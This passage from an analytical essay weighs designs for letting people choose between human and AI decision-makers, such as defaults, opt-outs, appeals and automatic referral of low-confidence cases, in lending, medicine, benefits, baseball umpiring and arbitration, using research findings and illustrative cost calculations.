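*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people making health, consumer, environmental and other choices. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points on average. Across all the data, the effect was 0.68 of a standard deviation. Results varied a great deal. The effect was clearly in the expected direction in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and clearly in the opposite direction in two.

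Defaults can work because people read them as recommendations, come to see them as what they already have, or find accepting them less effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where one of the first two reasons applied. A bank that calls its model "our standard process" is arguably recommending it, and should expect fewer people to opt out than if it described the AI and human options neutrally.

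Researchers have since argued about how far the published studies exaggerate the effects of nudges, which are techniques, including defaults, that steer people's choices without removing any options. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 of a standard deviation. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data to allow for studies that went unpublished because their results were disappointing, and got an average of 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, their estimate was 0.12, down from 0.58, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided.

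Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this correction assumes the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so a bell curve centred near zero implies a great many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. The same data would arise if most nudges did little, some did a lot and few backfired. We can't tell from the published results alone which explanation is right.

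This is a good objection, and it makes the average less important than the variation around it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found in their own tests that, if anything, large default effects seemed to be missing from the literature, but they advise caution because the results varied so widely. A default will probably keep some loan applicants on a track they wouldn't have picked, but the bank would have to test its own form to learn how many.

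A default's large initial effect can also fade. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an American employer where 86% of new staff joined the pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Yet Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money. A loan applicant assigned to an AI by default has less opportunity to opt out, since the model may decide within minutes.

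None of this research tested a default between a human and an AI. The Philippine hiring experiment required applicants to choose, and 22% picked a human. If the average default effect applied there, and a required choice fell midway between the two defaults, about 10% would get a human with AI as the default and about 37% with a human as the default. These estimates are rough at best, because a required choice may not fall midway. In an organ donation experiment that *The Limits of Defaults* also describes, 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose.

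A bank could briefly require every applicant to choose between a human and the AI, to see how many want a human when neither is the default. Applicants would need information to choose well. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, recommend telling people about the waiting time, accuracy and consistency of each route. They also warn that even misleading explanations can greatly increase trust in an automated system, so a persuasive explanation could discourage people who have good reason to opt out.

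### Five ways to arrange the two tracks

An organisation has more options than a choice of default and a box to tick. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Who has to act | Who gets left behind | Human reviews | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, with an opt-out | The applicant, before the decision | People who don't know the model will misjudge them | One per opt-out | Fewer only if humans do better on the cases of people who opt out |
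| AI first, with an appeal | The applicant, after a refusal | Wrongly refused people who don't appeal | One per appeal | Can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals |
| Human first, with AI on request | The applicant | People a human misjudges who don't ask for the AI | Nearly one per case | Usually more, because most people stay with the human |
| AI refers doubtful cases to humans | The organisation | People the model misjudges with confidence | As many as the organisation allows | Fewer if humans do better on doubtful cases |
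| Human and AI both review | The organisation | Depends on the rule for disagreements | One per case, plus any tie-breaks | Fewer errors of one kind, often more of the other |

California lets a business offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. With an opt-out, reviewers spend some of their time on people the model would have approved, which doesn't happen with appeals.

When a human and an AI both review each case, there has to be a rule for disagreements, and the choice of rule affects which errors are more common. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers and wrongly approves 30% of bad ones, while its officers wrongly refuse 20% and wrongly approve 40%. If their errors are independent, the lender would wrongly refuse only 2% of good borrowers if it approved anyone whom either one approved, but it would also approve 58% of bad ones. If it required both to approve, it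 would approve only 12% of bad borrowers but wrongly refuse 28% of good ones. Sending disagreements to a second officer avoids both extremes but requires more reviews. In practice, officers and models make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion helps less than in this example.

The lenient rule suits benefits claims where a wrongful refusal could leave someone without food, and the strict one suits decisions to impose a penalty. Both are expensive because a person has to read every file. Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations favoured giving every job applicant both a human and an AI interview, but an employer with thousands of applicants would have to pay for thousands of human interviews.

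### How automatic referral works

Automatic referral puts the burden of spotting a doubtful case on the organisation. At a bank it would work like this:

1. The model gives each application a prediction and a measure of its confidence. With a language model, the bank can run the same question several times and count how often the answers match.
2. The bank uses past cases with known outcomes to work out how often the model is right at each level of confidence.
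3. The bank sets a threshold. The model decides cases above it, and loan officers decide cases below it.
4. If too many cases fall below the threshold for the officers to handle, the bank lowers it, so that they see only the most doubtful ones.
5. The bank compares decisions with later outcomes and updates the figures from the second step.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best threshold for referring cases to an expert when they have to queue. The system should refer a case if the expected harm from the model's error is greater than the burden of the review, including the extra waiting it causes for later cases. The best threshold therefore changes with the backlog, so a case worth referring when the queue is short may not be worth referring when 50 others are waiting.

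Their calculation assumes that the experts are always right. If loan officers also make mistakes, the bank should compare their error rate with the model's. Let *a* be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, *h* the chance that an officer is wrong, *L* the cost of a mistake and *r* the cost of a review, including delay. Referral is worthwhile when

*a* − *h* > *r* ÷ *L*

If a review costs $60 and a mistake costs $2,000, a review is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 3 percentage points. So if officers err on 20% of such files, the bank should refer them only when the model errs on more than 23%. Low model confidence is not enough reason to refer a case, because the case can be hard for officers too. Officers' error rates can also change with their workload, so the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets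 upper and lower limits on how much work goes to people.

The main advantage of referral is that it reaches people who would never ask for a human. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a system that classifies medical notes referred 27.7% of its cases. Those cases included about 861 of its roughly 1,425 mistakes. Accuracy was 84.4% on the cases the system kept and 71.5% across all cases. Clinicians didn't review the referred cases, so the study shows that the system can flag many of its errors but not that people would fix them.

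The system also kept about 564 wrong answers, or 40% of the total. Other tests show the same limit. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that judge whether a text is favourable to a particular person or organisation. In one set of texts, the models were wrong about 42% of the time in the tenth of cases where they were least confident, compared with 13% overall. Low confidence is a useful warning sign, but that tenth contained only about a third of all errors in the first set and about 44% in a second.

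The model makes some of the remaining errors with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that assess other models' answers, counts errors made at 90% confidence or more separately because a confidence threshold won't catch them. Such an error may occur when a loan applicant's credit record contains a stranger's unpaid debts. Her file resembles thousands of others that ended in default, so the model predicts default with high confidence. She can see the mistake immediately, so she still needs a way to appeal, even if the system refers uncertain cases to a human.

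Referral can also treat groups differently. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that several referral methods sent people a disproportionate number of cases from answer categories, such as particular diagnoses, that were rare in the training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that models are also less certain about under-represented groups of people, and that withholding uncertain predictions can widen gaps in accuracy. A bank's model might refer recent immigrants to an officer much more often than other applicants. That helps them if the officer can obtain foreign records, but it may only delay the decision if the officer has the same limited records as the model.

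### Baseball's human default

Major League Baseball adopted the reverse of the usual arrangement in 2026. A human umpire judges whether each pitch that the batter doesn't swing at passed through the strike zone, and calls it a strike or a ball. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final decision. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team can keep making challenges in the first nine innings until it has been wrong twice. A challenge is an appeal from a human to a machine, not an opt-out, because the umpire has already made the call.

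Players seldom challenge calls. Three weeks into the season, they had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Over the whole regular season they made 10,557 challenges, about four per game, and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers, who have the best view, won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

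Most wrong calls probably stand. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that umpires got about 92.8% of calls right in 2025. At roughly 158 calls per game, that would mean about 11 wrong calls, but challenges corrected only two or three per game in 2026. On that estimate, challenges correct about a fifth of the mistakes. The comparison is rough because it combines two seasons and the two sources may define the strike zone slightly differently.

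Because wrong challenges are limited, players have a reason to save challenges for calls they feel sure about or that matter a great deal. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) reports that, up to mid-June, players won only 46.5% of challenges at the most important moments in games, compared with 51% to 57% at other times. They may have taken more chances when a success would be worth more. Teams made no challenges in 9.3% of their games. Teams with the same rights also got very different value from them. Cincinnati gained an estimated 16.8 runs from challenges, while Cleveland lost 13.4.

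Baseball has advantages that a bank lacks. A challenge takes 15 to 20 seconds, and everyone accepts the machine's answer as correct. The two teams also want opposite results, so the batter has a reason to challenge a wrongly called strike, and the catcher a wrongly called ball. Nobody has a similar reason to appeal when a bank approves a loan it should have refused.

The league could let the cameras call every pitch, but it keeps human umpires as the default even though they are less accurate. CBS Sports quotes Dave Roberts, the Los Angeles Dodgers' manager, as saying he doesn't want to lose the "human element". Giving up some accuracy is reasonable in a game, where the human element is part of what people pay to watch. It would be much harder to justify in a benefits office if the agency knew its software made far fewer mistakes than its staff.

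### Arbitration's opt-in AI

The American Arbitration Association, which provides private judges for disputes between companies, also makes the human the default. Its AI arbitrator became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that rest entirely on documents (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The software reviews the parties' submissions, identifies the issues and drafts a decision, which a human then reviews (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026).

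*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that both sides must choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, or the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration. The association advertises time savings starting at 20% to 25% and cost savings of 35% to 45%. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent.

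Requiring both companies to consent makes the default much harder to leave. If each company independently had a 30% chance of accepting the AI, both would accept it in only 9% of disputes. Once a dispute has begun, the two sides are also unlikely to want the same process. A company that owes money may prefer the slower one, and each side may suspect a procedure that its opponent recommends. Companies can avoid some of these problems by agreeing to the AI arbitrator in their original contract, before either knows who will benefit. The slow start therefore doesn't show that companies distrust AI judgment in general. Four months was also a short time for new disputes to reach an award.

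Requiring both sides to agree makes sense when each has an equal stake in the result. It wouldn't work for a loan, because an applicant has no right to a human decision if the bank can veto her request for one.

### When is an opt-out worth offering?

An organisation should offer an opt-out when

errors avoided + value of having the choice > review costs + harm to others

The first term is the harm that the model's mistakes would do to the people who opt out, minus the harm that the human's mistakes do to them, so it is negative if the human does worse. The second term includes the reassurance that the opt-out gives people who never use it, but it shrinks if an employer treats a request for a human as evidence against the applicant. The last term covers other people's losses, such as those from bad loans or longer queues. These losses matter more in decisions about a loan or a job than in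 decisions about a patient's own treatment.

The table applies the rule to three services with 10,000 users each. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Loan | Medical diagnosis | Benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opt out | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Errors avoided | 15 fewer wrongful refusals at $2,000 each: +$30,000 | 10 more wrong diagnoses at $10,000 each: −$100,000 | 30 fewer wrongful refusals at $4,000 each: +$120,000 |
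| Value of having the choice | $3 per user: +$30,000 | $30 per user: +$300,000 | $5 per user: +$50,000 |
| Review costs | $60 each: −$30,000 | $150 each: −$75,000 | $100 each: −$30,000 |
| Harm to others | 12 extra defaults at $5,000 each: −$60,000 | Longer waits for other patients: −$50,000 | 15 extra wrongful payments at $4,000 each: −$60,000 |
| Total | −$30,000 | +$75,000 | +$80,000 |

The loan opt-out fails mainly because officers approve more people who don't repay. The bank could improve the result by letting officers depart from the model only for facts that a second person can check. If that cut the extra defaults from 12 to 4 and left everything else unchanged, the total would rise to +$10,000.

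A bank making this calculation for itself would probably give too little weight to the benefit of correcting a wrongful refusal, because most of that benefit goes to the borrower while the bank pays for the reviews and the loan defaults. Some opt-outs that are worthwhile overall will therefore lose the bank money, and it will offer them only if the law requires it or customers demand it.

The medical opt-out passes even though the doctors are less accurate, because patients value having the choice. It would fail if that value were below $22.50 per patient. Nobody has established what the value is, and surveys that ask people to pick between two described systems don't measure it. If patients know that the doctor makes more mistakes, they already allow for this when they say what the choice is worth to them, so the hospital shouldn't subtract the harm from those mistakes a second time.

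The benefits opt-out passes the test comfortably, but another design could do better for the same money. Instead of reviewing the 300 claimants who ask, caseworkers could review the 300 refusals about which the model is least certain. If they corrected 60 wrongful refusals, claimants would gain $240,000, twice as much as under the opt-out, and none would have had to ask. An opt-out that passes the test is better than nothing, but the agency should also do the same calculation for this kind of referral and for appeals before deciding.

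### What to measure

The sums above depend on figures that few organisations collect. One that runs two tracks should record:

- uptake by group, together with how many people in each group knew they had a choice;
- the error rate on each track, with wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals counted separately;
- how often reviewers reverse the model's decision, and how often later events support the reversal;
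- delay on each track, including the extra wait for people who didn't ask for a human;
- results for people who never opt out or appeal.

Ordinary records can show how many people opt out, how often decisions are reversed and how long people wait. Human and AI error rates are harder to compare, because people who opt out differ from those who stay and each case is normally decided only once.

Sending a random sample of cases to both tracks solves this problem. The model and an officer each judge the same file without using the other's answer. Because the sample is random, it resembles everyone who applies, including people who would never ask for a human. The bank can run the same comparison separately for people who opt out.

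Only the cases where the model and the loan officer disagree affect the comparison of their error rates, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong. Suppose a bank sends 2,000 applications to both, and they disagree about 300. The bank approves all 300 and waits to see who repays. If the model was right in 180 cases and the officer in 120, the model's error rate is 3 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The bank doesn't have to lend to people both would refuse, but if it doesn't, it can't estimate how many of those refusals were mistakes.

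A lender that approves every application on which the software and the human disagree will make some bad loans in order to learn which was right. A benefits agency could do the same by paying a claim whenever either the software or the caseworker approves it, so that no claimant loses by being in the sample. It would then need to investigate each disputed claim thoroughly, because there is no repayment record to show who was right. A hospital could send disputed cases to a second doctor or order another test.

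The random sample must include cases where the model is confident. Saketos and colleagues point out that a referral system gets feedback on the model's accuracy only when an expert reviews the case. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy on a type of case, it will stop referring those cases and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method reduces this risk by assuming the worst about the model's accuracy on types of case with few completed reviews. Continued random checks also detect later changes, such as a recession that makes once-safe borrowers risky.

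Randomly assigning each applicant to a single track, as in the Philippine experiment, is simpler and avoids interviewing anyone twice. But it requires more applicants to detect the same difference, because it compares different people instead of two judgments of the same person.

If recent immigrants make up 5% of applicants, a sample of 2,000 contains about 100 of them. The two tracks would disagree on perhaps 15 of those applications, too few to show which track works better for them. The bank could send a much larger share of recent immigrants' applications to both tracks and adjust for this when it calculates overall error rates. If officers proved more accurate for people without a credit history and the model more accurate for everyone else, the bank could give each group a different default and still let anyone switch.
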